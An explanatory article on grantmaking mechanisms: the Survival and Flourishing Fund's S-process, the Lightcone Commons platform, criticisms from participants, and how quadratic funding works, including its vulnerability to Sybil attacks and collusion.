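The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has changed the basic design several times. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) introduced three parallel panels, called tracks. The Main Track had six recommenders. The Freedom Track, which focuses on ways to stop AI from concentrating authority, had three, as did the Fairness Track, which focuses on ways to use AI to empower the disempowered. Applicants can flag their projects for the Freedom Track, the Fairness Track or both, but recommenders in every track may fund any application with a guaranteed place.

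A track is therefore a panel with its own budget, and it doesn't reserve money for a subject. In 2025 SFF expected the Freedom Track's recommenders to direct between $2 million and $4 million. They directed $13.99 million, almost as much as the Main Track's $14.97 million. Applications flagged for freedom, including those flagged for fairness too, received $11.82 million from all sources, so at least $2.17 million of the Freedom recommenders' money must have gone to projects that hadn't flagged their applications for freedom.

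The 2024 round also added a Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated participant whose curves are the average of everybody else's. This brings back some of the averaging that turn-taking avoids. If the funder in the worked example split the $300,000 equally between Alice, Bob, Carol and the simulated recommender, each would have $75,000. The simulated recommender would put all of its share into M, so M would receive $225,000 and S, Alice's favourite, would receive $75,000, a quarter less than before.

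Averaging needs a common scale, because otherwise the recommender who writes the biggest numbers has the most influence. SFF therefore weights the curves so that each recommender counts equally. In 2025 the average recommender directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the $34.33 million total.

The 2025 grants show both kinds of support. FAR AI, a safety research organisation, received $919,000, of which $676,000 came from the average recommender. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups working on AI risk, received $1,607,000, of which $1,561,000 came from the Freedom Track and nothing came from the average recommender. Even recommenders who liked the institute may have seen little value in giving it another dollar once it had $1.6 million from other people, so the zero doesn't show that most of them thought poorly of it.

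### Matching pledges and theme rounds

In 2025 SFF began offering part of its money as matching pledges, which an organisation can collect only by raising money elsewhere. The organisation chooses the matching rate and the deadline for raising the money. At 2x, the funder adds $2 for each outside dollar, so the organisation must raise $50,000 to collect a $100,000 pledge. At 0.25x, it must raise $400,000 to collect the same pledge.

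The algorithm boosts the evaluations of applicants who accept these terms, because each SFF dollar then seems to bring in outside money. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research group, accepted a pledge of $696,000 at 0.25x, so it had to raise nearly $2.8 million in outside money. The Flourishing Future Foundation accepted $270,000 at 3x and had to raise only $90,000. Pledges made up $9.71 million, or 28%, of the 2025 recommendations.

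SFF hopes that pledges will encourage other donors and make organisations less dependent on SFF. Whether the boost is fair depends on what those donors would have given anyway. An organisation that already expects to raise $3 million can pledge to raise it, and the algorithm then credits SFF's money with donations it did not cause.

Most recently, in 2026, SFF added three theme rounds, on climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. Tallinn funds all three, and SFF planned to give $2 million to $4 million in each, compared with $10 million to $20 million in the Main Track. Each round has its own expert recommenders, who consider only applications to that round. This helps subjects that might have no supporter among recommenders chosen mainly for their knowledge of AI. Animal charities also never compete directly with AI projects, so no recommender has to judge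 which is a better use of money.

### Lightcone Commons, a second version

SFF's recent rounds serve one funder. In July 2026, Oliver Habryka, whose team had helped build the software for SFF's process, launched Lightcone Commons to offer much the same process to many funders. The platform is open to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. For the first round, Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that others contributed another $10 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, tentatively planned to give about $5 million.

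Each recommender submits a funding order, the sequence in which they would spend money if they were the only funder. They might fund Alpha until another dollar there is no better than a dollar to Beta, then fund both until another dollar to either is no better than a dollar to Gamma, and so on. The order contains the same information as a set of marginal value functions, except for their arbitrary units. Funders can write these orders for projects, recommenders, or a mixture, so a donor who knows one field well can choose projects there and defer to a recommender on everything else.

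When several people want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to the total each is giving away. In an example from *Lightcone Commons*, one funder wants a project to receive $100,000 in total and another wants it to receive $150,000. They share the first $100,000, and the second funder alone pays the remaining $50,000. If their budgets are equal, the first pays $50,000 and the second pays $100,000. If the second funder's budget is three times the first's, they pay $25,000 and $125,000. The same rule applies when two funders both defer to Alice.

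Recommenders should list far more projects than their own budgets could cover, because others often share the cost. If Alice directs $1 million and other people pay half the cost of her favourite projects, she can help fund projects that cost $2 million in total.

Nobody on the platform can veto a grant that somebody else wants to make. Habryka also dropped several of SFF's requirements. Recommenders don't have to attend meetings or read every application, and applicants don't need a speculation grant first. There are no tracks, and matching pledges get no automatic boost. Recommenders may treat a pledge as evidence that a grant would achieve more, but they decide how much weight to give it. Sponsors can still advertise for a particular kind of project. For example, the nonprofit Ought sponsors Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* route, and applications made through it also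 join the standard round.

The platform's 3% fee covers legal checks and payment, and funders owe it even if they send the money themselves. Recommenders earn a standard 2% of the money they direct, so one who directed $2 million in a round would earn $40,000. Habryka expects new recommenders to spend at least 40 to 50 hours getting started, and then at least 20 to 30 hours on each round.

Habryka plans to run a round every three months, while an SFF round takes six to eight months. He hopes to move to monthly rounds in 2027, which would cut the average wait for a decision to two or three weeks. The platform had decided its first grants by November 2026.

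### Waiting for somebody else to pay

Lightcone Commons explains that donors would rather give last, because whatever others pay towards a shared favourite leaves them more money for the projects that only they care about. Investors, by contrast, want to buy into a promising company first, when shares are cheapest.

Suppose Alice and Bob have $100,000 each, and both think the best project is P, which needs exactly $100,000. Each values a dollar to P at 2 units. Each also has a pet project, and values a dollar to it at 1 unit and a dollar to the other's pet project at nothing. If both are honest, they each pay $50,000 towards P and spend the rest on their own pet project. Each then gets 2 × 100,000 + 1 × 50,000 = 250,000 units of value.

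If Alice pretends to have no interest in P, Bob pays for all of it and Alice spends her whole $100,000 on her pet project. She gets 300,000 units and Bob gets 200,000. But if Bob pretends too, P gets nothing and they end with 100,000 units each, the worst result for both. This is like the game of chicken, where a player gains by bluffing only if the other gives way.

Turn-taking doesn't prevent this. A recommender who enters an honest curve won't overpay for a project that others have already funded, but the algorithm can't distinguish an honest zero from a strategic one. Near the end, the 2021 recommenders could see how changing a number would redirect the money, and they relied on a shared commitment to enter what they believed. Anyone who praised P in a meeting and then gave it a zero would have to explain why. The funder, whose money it is, could also cut that person's share or leave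 them out of the next round, so recommenders who want to be invited back have a good reason to be honest.

Funders are harder to discipline because the money is theirs. On Lightcone Commons, any change to one funder's budget or order gives all the others a chance to respond, and the round closes only when everyone approves their own final allocation. This prevents a funder from quietly withdrawing from a shared project at the last minute and leaving the others to pay for it. If the changes repeat in a cycle, Habryka can arrange a compromise or remove a funder. Once the round closes, funders have two months to send the money, and the platform permanently bars anyone who doesn't.

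Tallinn's condition for the first round was another defence against free riding, since donors who waited for him to pay risked losing his $10 million. Openness is a weaker defence. By default, all participants can see recommenders' funding orders, which makes a sudden loss of interest easy to notice but also lets a would-be free rider see who else is likely to pay.

Splitting costs by budget also lets funders reduce their share of a project by putting less money through the platform. If Alice and Bob each give away $1 million through it, they pay $50,000 each for a shared project costing $100,000. If Alice brings only $250,000 and gives the rest privately, her share drops to $20,000. But she would have to find and check her private grants without the platform's help, so this is less attractive for small sums than for large ones.

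Applicants can also influence the curves. In the worked example, Alice thought S could use up to $200,000, and S received $100,000. If the theorist had convinced her that the project could use at most $100,000, her straight line would have fallen twice as fast and S would have received only about $63,000. Applicants therefore gain by describing ambitious plans for money they may never receive. A recommender who notices this can bend the curve to correct for it.

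Paying recommenders a percentage of the money funders let them direct gives them a reason to hold views that rich donors like. Habryka would address this by letting funders read the recommenders' arguments and watch them debate before committing any money. He suggests about ten hours of this for a funder who doesn't already trust someone on the platform.

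## How well has the S-process worked?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributed $2 million in 2019 and about $35 million in 2025, though the total didn't rise every year. The figures below add up the rounds in *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and, for 2025, the grants and pledges SFF expected to pay.

| Year | Total |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | $19.4 million |
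| 2022 | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | $34.9 million |

The 2023 figure includes $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme whose grants Jaan Tallinn asked SFF to announce with its own. The 2025 figure includes $9.71 million in matching pledges, so SFF would pay about $25 million if no organisation raised the outside money. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counts about $29 million of the 2025 recommendations as AI and $2.5 million as biosecurity. For 2026, SFF planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its rounds.

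Before each round, SFF publishes an estimate of the total funding, which for 2025 was $10 million to $20 million. The total exceeded the estimate in eight of the twelve rounds up to 2025, including the last six, and never fell short of it. Funders who see the recommendations and then give more than planned presumably like them. This suggests that the process finds projects its funders value, but it is weak evidence of how much good the projects do. SFF's announcements list recipients and amounts but not what the recipients achieved, so they don't show whether the recommenders chose well.

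### Does the money go to projects that divide the recommenders?

SFF intends the S-process to fund projects that have a single champion. Its 2025 results allow a rough test of whether this happens, because they break down each grant by the three tracks and the simulated average recommender.

The Main Track directed 44% of the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended, the Freedom Track 41%, the average recommender 10% and the Fairness Track 5%. Of the 88 grants, 74 got more than half their money from a single track. Those 74 came to $27.1 million, or 79% of the $34.33 million recommended. Fifty-one projects, which received $16.5 million in total, got at least 80% of their money from a single track. If everyone had agreed about every project, each grant would have had roughly the same mixture as the total, and none would have got more than half its money from one track.

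Thirty projects got all of their funding from one track. Their grants were usually fairly small, averaging about $150,000, compared with more than $500,000 for the other projects. Exceptions included the biosecurity group SecureBio, which received $754,000 entirely from the Main Track.

The average recommender was the main source of money for only four grantees, which received $2.7 million in total. The largest was FAR AI, which also received money from every track. One would expect this pattern for a project that many people like moderately.

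But turn-taking can produce lopsided grants even when recommenders almost agree. Suppose Alice and Bob each have $100,000 to give to two projects, P and Q. Alice values the first dollar to P at 10 and the first dollar to Q at 9.9, while Bob values Q's at 10 and P's at 9.9. For both of them, the value of another dollar to a project falls in a straight line, reaching zero when the project has $200,000. Alice gives her first dollar to P and Bob gives his to Q. Both projects' funding then grows at the same rate, so Alice keeps slightly preferring P and Bob keeps slightly preferring Q until their money runs out. Each project ends up with $100,000, all from one recommender.

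Each track is a panel of several people, so the Main Track's $754,000 for SecureBio could have come from one recommender or from all six. A project funded by two tracks might have had only one strong supporter in each. The 79% figure therefore shows that the panels spent their money very differently, but not how often one recommender got a project funded that the others disliked.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) got nearly all its money from the Freedom Track and only $46,000 from the Main Track. That split makes it look like the clearest example of a divisive project, but conflicts of interest may partly explain it. Two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI, and neither could have funded it if SFF still applied its 2021 rule on such conflicts.

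Public objections are more direct evidence of division, and there were few. The only grants that anyone publicly disowned were Ovelle Bio's and a $30,000 grant to Zig Zag Technology, which together made up 2% of the money. Recommenders may object more often in private, but the published record contains little sign of projects that most of the group actively opposed.

Some unusual research did better than we would expect if such work depended on a single champion. John Wentworth, David Lorell and James Payor, who each lead their own research, received recommendations of between $202,000 and $258,000, about what the theorist seeking two years' salary would need. All three had money from the Main Track, the Freedom Track and the average recommender, so none depended on a single panel.

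### Most of the rejecting happens earlier

Recommenders considered about 120 proposals in 2025 and funded 88, or nearly three-quarters. Before they met, SFF's 30 to 40 speculators had done much of the selecting by making early grants, called speculation grants. The theorist's chances probably depend at least as much on finding a sympathetic speculator as on a sympathetic recommender.

Speculators can act quickly because each decides alone, and the later round gives some idea of how often the recommenders disagree with them. In 2025, seven speculation grants were larger than the amount the full process later recommended. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, for example, had a speculation grant of $235,000 and a recommendation of $85,000. The seven excesses totalled $590,000, or about 8% of the speculation money awarded to organisations in the final list. The true total may be higher, because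 that list leaves out applicants who received a speculation grant but no recommendation.

### Too many applications for the time available

After his first round in 2021, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the process rewarded applicants who asked for a lot of money, were easy to understand and knew insiders. Asking for a lot helps because it lengthens the recommenders' curves. Being easy to understand helps because recommenders are short of time. That round had four meetings, each lasting hours, on top of reading and research, and Mowshowitz felt this was both a lot of time and far too little to allocate $9.6 million. Knowing insiders helps because a recommender who already knows an applicant can skip some of the work. The theorist, with an obscure idea and perhaps no contacts, would do badly on the last two counts.

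The pressure has since grown. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the 2026 round had better tools, more money and much better projects, and that he would have been happy for his choices to receive vastly more than the round could pay. But he says that nobody could keep all the applications in mind, that the process "was clearly breaking down", and that procedures made recommenders revisit every application several times, to little purpose. He still views SFF positively overall, and says it is unusually good at getting everyone not to game the system and at shutting out those who try.

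Zach Stein-Perlman, who served on the Main Track in the same round, was harsher in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), which he published before the funders had decided what to fund. He found that the compulsory tasks alone took far longer than the promised 30 hours. One instruction was to spend an hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and scoring each for interest from 0 to 4, which allows 18 to 24 seconds per application. Recommenders also had a reason to do more than the compulsory work, because the funder settles their budgets at the end and those who put in more time tend to get more money to direct.

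The organisers replied that recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50. The number to skim had risen by about 80 since 2025, but the rest of the workload had not changed. They also pointed out that the software lets people claim proposals for closer study, which answers part of his complaint that everyone was evaluating everything. Their reply doesn't contradict his main point about hours, which Mowshowitz shares.

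Stein-Perlman and the organisers disagree mostly about how widespread the software problems were. Stein-Perlman complained that the program regularly deleted his changes. The organisers searched their edit log and found one note that had reverted to an earlier version and three that had lost text, all recoverable. Another bug made it impossible to finish the skimming task. It affected three proposals, and the organisers fixed it within a day of hearing about it. They also corrected his claim that AI had generated the confusing proposal names, which staff had written by hand.

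Stein-Perlman's criticism of the curves is more fundamental, because the algorithm can only be as good as the numbers people enter. One experienced recommender's curves at first implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million. After Stein-Perlman objected, the recommender raised the limit for some applicants. A member of the round who thought they might be that recommender replied that the figures made more sense in context, but agreed with the rest of the criticism.

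Only one organisation received more than $1.7 million in 2025, but a limit of that size can also affect smaller grants, because the end point of a straight curve changes the value of the dollars before it. If the first dollar is worth 10 and the curve reaches zero at $1.7 million, the dollar after the first million is worth 4.1. If the curve reaches zero at $3.4 million instead, the same dollar is worth 7.1. A recommender who chooses the end point carelessly could therefore underfund a large organisation well before it reaches the limit.

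Matching pledges made this worse. Stein-Perlman suspects that several recommenders kept the default pledge settings, and he says that SFF explained the details only at the very end. He also thinks recommenders paid too little attention to how long an applicant's existing money would last and to whether Good Ventures would cover the cost anyway, in which case SFF's grant would mainly save Dustin Moskovitz money.

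Applicants have complaints too. Decisions come once a year, five months after the deadline, and Stein-Perlman considers the application form exceptionally long. A commenter used to applying to the US National Institutes of Health, where proposals can exceed 100 pages, found SFF's form much easier, although repetitive. The organisers fear that a shorter form would attract more low-effort applications, which would take up the recommenders' attention. They also note that speculators approved over $8 million in grants in April and May 2026, which shortens the wait for the projects that receive them.

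Even so, Stein-Perlman calls the decisions moderately good. He guesses that SFF achieves over half the value that a better system could get from the same budget. This is one participant's impression, based partly on earlier rounds, and he gives no calculation. If he is roughly right, better software and training might add more value than a large budget increase.

### Would a foundation do better?

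Stein-Perlman blames most of SFF's problems on poor execution. In *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* (2026), he asks whether the design itself has drawbacks compared with a permanent foundation such as Coefficient Giving, but doesn't reach a verdict.

A foundation can steer the groups it funds, for example by offering a laboratory $1 million on condition that it publishes its safety tests, or by promising to renew a grant if the first year goes well. An S-process recommender can say what they would like a laboratory to do, but the laboratory doesn't know whether that person will have any money to direct next year. A foundation can also keep its reasoning and its grants private. This matters if, say, a project concerns an unfixed weakness in DNA screening, because an ordinary S-process application would go to a dozen people.

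Staff who stay for years can also follow a grantee's progress. Stein-Perlman wrote that SFF has no institutional knowledge and convenes a new panel every year. The organisers called both claims overstatements. Between three and six of the six to twelve recommenders usually return, and the paid staff and the speculators also carry knowledge from one year to the next. Still, nobody is responsible for a particular applicant over time. Oliver Habryka believes an S-process could do much better at this than Coefficient Giving, though he admits the idea is largely unproven.

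Active grantmaking is harder to fit into the design, because a recommender who returns to another job after three months can't commit to finding a founder and seeing the project through. One commenter who searches for projects in reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology in reproduction, said each grant takes at least days, and more often weeks or months. Much of this effort is wasted if no funder has set aside a budget beforehand.

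SFF has tried to fill the gap from outside the S-process. In 2024 it created an Initiative Committee that makes grants without waiting for applications. That year it also recommended $4.1 million in a round solely for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are mechanisms built into AI chips to enforce agreed rules on their use. Speculators can also do some of the searching for projects, but one commenter thought their budgets were too small for biology projects that need hundreds of thousands of dollars.

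On Lightcone Commons, funders can give selected people budgets for immediate grants. If one of them advances a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that project refills the budget. Good judges can therefore keep making grants with the same money, while bad ones gradually run out. Someone recruiting a founder at least knows how much they can promise. But if the next round rejects the project, their budget isn't refilled, which may discourage them from backing ideas that only they find convincing.

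The main argument for the S-process is that recommenders criticise each other in front of the donor. Habryka contends that they have less reason than a foundation's staff to present a united front, because they don't share a reputation. The 2026 round offers some evidence for this. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post couldn't recall another grantmaker publicly explaining why their own foundation was doing a poor job. But a fellow recommender said SFF had suggested that they wait to write about their biggest concern until SFF had settled a policy in September.

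Stein-Perlman doubts that competition protects donors from people who are merely persuasive. Recommenders know they are competing, and they do better if the funder likes what they say. Large sums can depend on this. In 2025, the three Freedom Track recommenders directed an average of $4.7 million each, nearly eight times the $600,000 average for the three Fairness Track recommenders. Tallinn decided how far to trust each recommender after the debate. He may have found the Freedom Track's arguments better, or he may have agreed with them from the start.

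A donor who wants to keep control will see this as a strength, and Stein-Perlman acknowledges that SFF avoids giving its grantmakers a lot of power. But it makes planning hard. Tallinn fixes the total budget and its division among recommenders only at the end, so even the recommenders have little idea what an applicant will receive. An organisation deciding whether to hire in June may have nothing better to go on than the size of last year's grant.

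A foundation can combine program officers with the S-process by having its staff serve as recommenders. Lightcone Commons has recruited Caleb Parikh, who heads two grantmaking funds, and both funds planned to put about $2 million into its first round.

### The first Lightcone Commons round

Lightcone Commons tests whether the same basic design works better with fewer compulsory tasks. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, and tentative offers at launch came to about $24 million. Applications closed on 23 August 2026, with recommendations due around 23 October. *Lightcone Commons* announced by mid-November that the round's grants were decided, less than three months after the deadline. SFF took five months from its own deadline. Some of that speed may come from the system being new and its founder being able to give it his full attention, so later rounds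 will be a better test.

Applicants had to complete only four sections, and people could receive money without applying. Mowshowitz planned to skip applications outside his main interests. A project outside everyone's interests might therefore go unread, whereas SFF requires at least a glance at each application.

The platform isn't fully independent of SFF either. Mowshowitz and Soares, both SFF recommenders in 2025, were among the first to join it, and Tallinn was the largest prospective funder. An applicant SFF turned down may meet some of the same judges there. SFF also recommended $1.3 million for Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, in 2025.

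### The unilateralist's curse

Letting one champion fund a project is especially risky when the project could do harm, because of the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, and they have slightly different estimates of its value. One of them will act if the most optimistic thinks it's worthwhile, even if the others are right that it's a mistake. The problem gets worse as more people are able to act, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who is badly wrong.

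Some projects would do harm, such as publishing research that makes a dangerous virus easier to build. If each of twelve recommenders has an independent 5% chance of mistaking such a project for a good one, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The table compares three rules for approving a grant, both for a harmful project like this and for an excellent but strange one that each recommender has a 20% chance of recognising.

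| Who must approve | Harmful project gets funded | Excellent, strange project gets funded |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of twelve recommenders | 46% | 93% |
| A program officer and one colleague | 0.25% | 4% |
| At least seven of twelve recommenders | under 0.001% | 0.4% |

In this example, the S-process is by far the best rule for the strange project and by far the worst for the harmful one. The probabilities are invented, and real judgements aren't independent, because recommenders talk to each other and a specialist who explains the danger may persuade everyone. But even if discussion cut each person's chance of error from 5% to 2%, there would still be about a 22% chance that someone would support the harmful project.

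How much this matters depends on how much harm a mistake can do. If the theorist's idea is worthless, the funder loses only $200,000 and the champion has less to spend on other projects. A funder can afford many such errors in exchange for one success. But a dangerous publication can hurt people who had no part in the decision, and that harm is unrelated to the size of the grant. One-champion funding therefore suits projects that can do no worse than fail. Other projects need some further check.

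At SFF, Tallinn provides the check because he can reduce or cancel any recommendation, but a single donor can miss a danger as easily as anyone else. SFF has also tried eligibility rules intended to limit the share of money going to advocacy. Stein-Perlman found these rules confusing and worries that they exclude good projects, which is the usual drawback of restricting champions.

Nobody at Lightcone Commons can veto a grant the way Tallinn can. Habryka reserves the right to refuse to send a grant through the platform's own nonprofit or company, but *Lightcone Commons* also lets funders pay recipients directly. Each funder who joins makes it more likely that someone will back the theorist, but also that someone will back a project everyone else considers dangerous.

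## How does quadratic funding work, and what does it assume?

In quadratic funding, a sponsor supplies a matching pool, people give their own money to the projects they like, and a formula sets the match. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl proposed it in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) for sponsors who want to support public goods but don't know which ones people need. Nobody has to rank the projects, although the sponsor may want to approve the list. A project with only one donor gets no match, whereas an S-process recommender can fund a project that nobody else likes.

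To find a project's total funding F, take the square root of each donation, add the roots together, and square the result:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ is the first person's donation, c₂ the second person's, and so on. The match is F minus what the donors gave. Suppose three projects each raise $100 and the pool holds $5,000:

| Project | Donations | F | Ideal match | Share of the $5,000 pool |
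|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 donors of $1 | $10,000 | $9,900 | $4,853 |
| B | 4 donors of $25 | $400 | $300 | $147 |
| C | 1 donor of $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |

The ideal matches come to $10,200, so the organisers pay about 49 cents of each dollar.

Supporters get more funding by backing one project than by splitting between two. If 50 of A's donors moved to a second project, each project would have an F of $2,500, and their combined $5,000 would be half of A's original $10,000.

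### Why the formula uses square roots

The square roots come from an argument about when donors stop giving. Suppose each person cares only about their own benefit and knows what it is worth in dollars. Let Vᵢ′ be the value to person i of another dollar of funding. Without a match, each dollar donated adds a dollar of funding, so person i stops giving when Vᵢ′ = 1. If 100 people benefit equally, another dollar would then be worth $100 to them in total, but nobody gives it.

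Now apply the formula, and write S for the sum of the square roots, so that F = S². By calculus, a small extra donation from person i raises F by S/√cᵢ dollars for each dollar given. The person therefore stops when

Vᵢ′ × S/√cᵢ = 1, or Vᵢ′ = √cᵢ/S.

If we add up this equation over all the donors, the square roots in the numerators sum to S, so the right-hand side is S/S and the marginal benefits sum to 1. The last dollar of funding therefore brings the group one dollar of benefit. This is the best place to stop funding, provided each extra dollar is worth less than the one before.

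In project A, S is 100 and each donor's square root is 1, so an extra cent from one donor raises the total by about a dollar. Donors will pay that cent as long as another dollar for A is worth at least a cent to each of them, which adds up to at least a dollar across all 100. In B, a donor's extra dollar raises the total by $4, and in C by $1.

A project like Commec needs enough money to pay a whole developer, so its returns don't fall steadily as donations grow, and nobody would want to give unless others were going to. Buterin and colleagues suggest letting people make and withdraw pledges during a fixed period, so that no donor gets stuck supporting a project that can't reach its minimum.

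### When the pool is too small

The proof assumes that the sponsor pays the whole match. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini, 2020) shows how quickly this becomes unaffordable. If each donor gives $1, the required match is $9,900 for 100 donors, $39,800 for 200 and $999,000 for 1,000. The economist Luis Freitas concludes in *Some thoughts on quadratic funding* (2023) that when there are many donors, the rule helps a funder who already has nearly all the money find out what people want, but is a poor way to raise more.

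Buterin and colleagues therefore describe a capped version, in which a project keeps its donations and receives a fraction α of its ideal match. With α at 0.49, as in the example, an extra dollar from one of A's donors raises A's funding by about $49.50 instead of $100, so donors stop giving sooner.

Suppose the donations in the table are what people settle on when they expect projects to receive 49% of the ideal match. The last dollar A receives is then worth $2.02 to its donors as a group, compared with $1.62 for B and $1.00 for C. With a full pool, all three figures would be $1.00. A and B are underfunded, and the money is also divided wrongly among the projects, because moving a dollar from C to A would add about a dollar of benefit.

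Buterin and colleagues reply that the division is still nearly right if every project has many donors, because each project is then underfunded by about the same factor, 1/α. Pasquini finds that the errors grow as the pool shrinks relative to the ideal matches and as projects differ more in how evenly their donors give. With almost no pool, the system is nearly the same as ordinary giving.

The fraction also changes with every donation. Suppose a 101st person gives A $1. With an unlimited pool, A's total would rise by $201. With a $5,000 pool, A gains only $3.83, made up of the donor's dollar and $2.83 that the formula takes from B. Freitas notes that nobody had proved the capped rule efficient when α adjusts to use up the pool exactly. A sponsor could fix α beforehand, but would have to set it low to avoid overspending and might leave money unspent.

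*Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (Pasquini, 2022) tries to fix how the money is divided by sharing out only the pool, in proportion to each project's F, and saving the donations for the next round. A would get $4,762, B $190 and C $48. C's donor would pay $100 to send C $48, and might reasonably donate elsewhere. Pasquini argues that this rule makes the last dollar equally valuable across projects if donors have full information. But the argument sums conditions that hold only if everyone gives to every project. When the pool is fixed, moving money to one project takes it from the others, so no donor has a reason to give to all of them.

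### When one donor poses as many

Suppose C's donor splits the same $100 across 100 accounts and gives $1 from each. C's ideal match rises from $0 to $9,900, the same as A's. After scaling, A and C get about $2,463 each and B gets about $75, so A and B each lose about half of their match. If the donor controls C and keeps its money, the donor also gets the $100 back.

This is a Sybil attack, and a small α gives little protection against it. Buterin and colleagues calculate that a fraudster with 20 accounts doubles their money when α is 0.1. They leave out the unmatched part of the donations, which the capped rule also passes on to the project. With that included, $20 from 20 accounts becomes $58. They also say that a fraudster needs more than 1/α accounts to profit, so more than ten here, but under the capped rule two are enough.

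Real people can do the same thing by agreement. Buterin and colleagues take some comfort in how hard such groups are to hold together. If 100 people each put in $1,000 and share the proceeds equally, a member who secretly keeps the $1,000 loses only about $200 of the payout and ends up $800 better off. One person with 100 accounts doesn't have this problem, because that person controls all the contributions.

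Repeated rounds make it easier to keep an agreement to fund each other's projects. Pasquini imagines two project leaders with $100 each and an unlimited matching pool. If each gives everything to their own project, each project gets $100. If each splits their money equally between the two projects, each project gets $200. But if one splits their money and the other keeps all $100 for their own project, the cheater's project gets $291 and the other gets $50, so in a single round both are tempted to cheat. If they expect to meet in every future round, each can punish cheating by withdrawing support. Pasquini calculates that backing 25 projects in the hope of return support pays off if only five of them reciprocate. If the pool covers only a twentieth of the ideal matches, about 15 must reciprocate.

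It's hard to say which of these arrangements are dishonest, since two leaders may back each other's work out of admiration. Buterin and colleagues admit to a paradox. They want the rule to encourage communities, but its proof assumes that donors have no strong ties to one another.

### When donors care about each other

Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) prove in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* that the rule pays too much when donors also value benefits to others, even if they never make a deal. In the earlier example, 100 people each gain a cent from another dollar for A. If each also counts everyone else's gain at a tenth of its value, the next dollar seems worth 10.9 cents to each of them, so they keep giving until the last dollar brings the group only about nine cents of direct benefit.

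When the matching pool is capped, the excess reduces what other projects receive. Miller and colleagues describe one project that benefits two people and another that benefits one. Donors who gain nothing themselves give to the second project to help that one person. As the number of these donors grows, the second project's share of the pool approaches 100%, although the first would help twice as many people.

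### When donors have to guess, or can't pay

To choose the best donation, people need to know roughly what everyone else will give. In an example from Freitas, 1,000 donors each give $1 to a project. If one of them gives $2 instead, the project's total rises by more than $800. Few people could work out their best donation in such a system, especially while everyone else is revising theirs. Freitas expects most to give whatever feels right and hope for a good match, and the proof doesn't cover people who behave like that.

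In *Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information*, Freitas and Maldonado (2022) studied donors who calculate perfectly but don't know each other's preferences. They found that quadratic funding is then efficient only under very special conditions. For one common family of benefit curves, it is efficient only when a person's best donation doesn't depend on what others give. Their numerical estimates showed larger efficiency losses with more donors. Freitas later described the effect of having more donors as mixed, because it depends on how quickly the benefit of extra funding declines.

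They still assume that donors know how much the project is worth to them. Someone who runs a DNA company may have a fair idea of what Commec is worth to it, but very few people could estimate what an unfinished theory of how AI systems generalise is worth to them.

Donors also need money to express what they know. Under the formula, somebody who values a project ten times as much as another donor gives 100 times as much, so the rule treats a $100 donation as a sign of ten times the benefit of a $1 donation. But the larger donor may just be richer. Buterin and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that society has distributed resources fairly. *A Mild Critique of Quadratic Funding* (2019) objects that somebody who earns $100 a day probably doesn't get ten times the satisfaction of somebody who earns $10. The rule maximises benefit as measured by willingness to pay, which isn't the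 same as well-being. The essay adds that people will work harder to exploit this difference as more money is at stake.

The square roots in quadratic funding reduce the advantage of wealth compared with ordinary fixed-rate matching, where $100 attracts 100 times as much as $1. But a graduate student with strong views and $5 to spare still has less influence than a moderately interested engineer with $500.

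### What the repairs cost

The most obvious fix is to check that each donor is a different person. Gitcoin's *quadratic funding* describes the rule as relying on outside systems to verify identity and resist Sybil attacks, often combined with a review after the round. Buterin and colleagues would also audit small groups that receive large matches, and fine fraudsters much more than they stole to make up for those who aren't caught. These measures take staff time and reduce donors' privacy, and strict checks will turn away some honest people. The checks also wouldn't stop C's donor from enlisting a hundred friends, since each friend is a real and different person.

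Organisers can make it harder to buy support from real people by hiding who gave to what. Bribing someone is then risky, because the recipient can't prove they kept the bargain. But *Public Goods Funding*, a set of notes on such mechanisms, points out that donors may also want proof that they took part, because a good reputation is one reason to give.

Two other repairs change the formula. Vitalik Buterin's *Pairwise coordination subsidies* starts from the fact that the match is a sum over pairs of donors. Each pair who support the same project add 2√(cᵢcⱼ) to it. A has 4,950 pairs, worth $2 each, which gives the $9,900. B has six pairs worth $50 each, and C has none. Buterin would multiply each pair's contribution by

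M/(M + T),

where M is a figure the organisers choose. T measures how much the two donors' giving overlaps: for every project, multiply their donations together and take the square root, then add up the results. Two people who put a lot of money into the same projects therefore attract less matching.

Suppose M is $5. Two conspirators who each give $1 million to a fake project would have had an ideal match of $2 million, but under the pairwise rule they get less than $10. However, the limit for k conspirators is k(k − 1)M, which for 100 accounts is $49,500, nearly ten times the whole pool in the example. If C's donor used 100 accounts to give $1 each, the ideal match would be $8,250, the same as for A's honest donors. The pairwise rule protects the pool from a few people with a lot of money, but it can't replace identity checks.

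It also hurts B, whose four donors have done nothing wrong. Because each pair shares $25 of support, B's ideal match falls from $300 to $50, and its share of the original $5,000 pool from $147 to $30. Buterin concedes that the rule works against people who share strong preferences, such as donors who support every climate project, but argues that close-knit groups need less help because they already have ways of cooperating. AI safety donors who read the same research and reach the same conclusions would also lose matching money.

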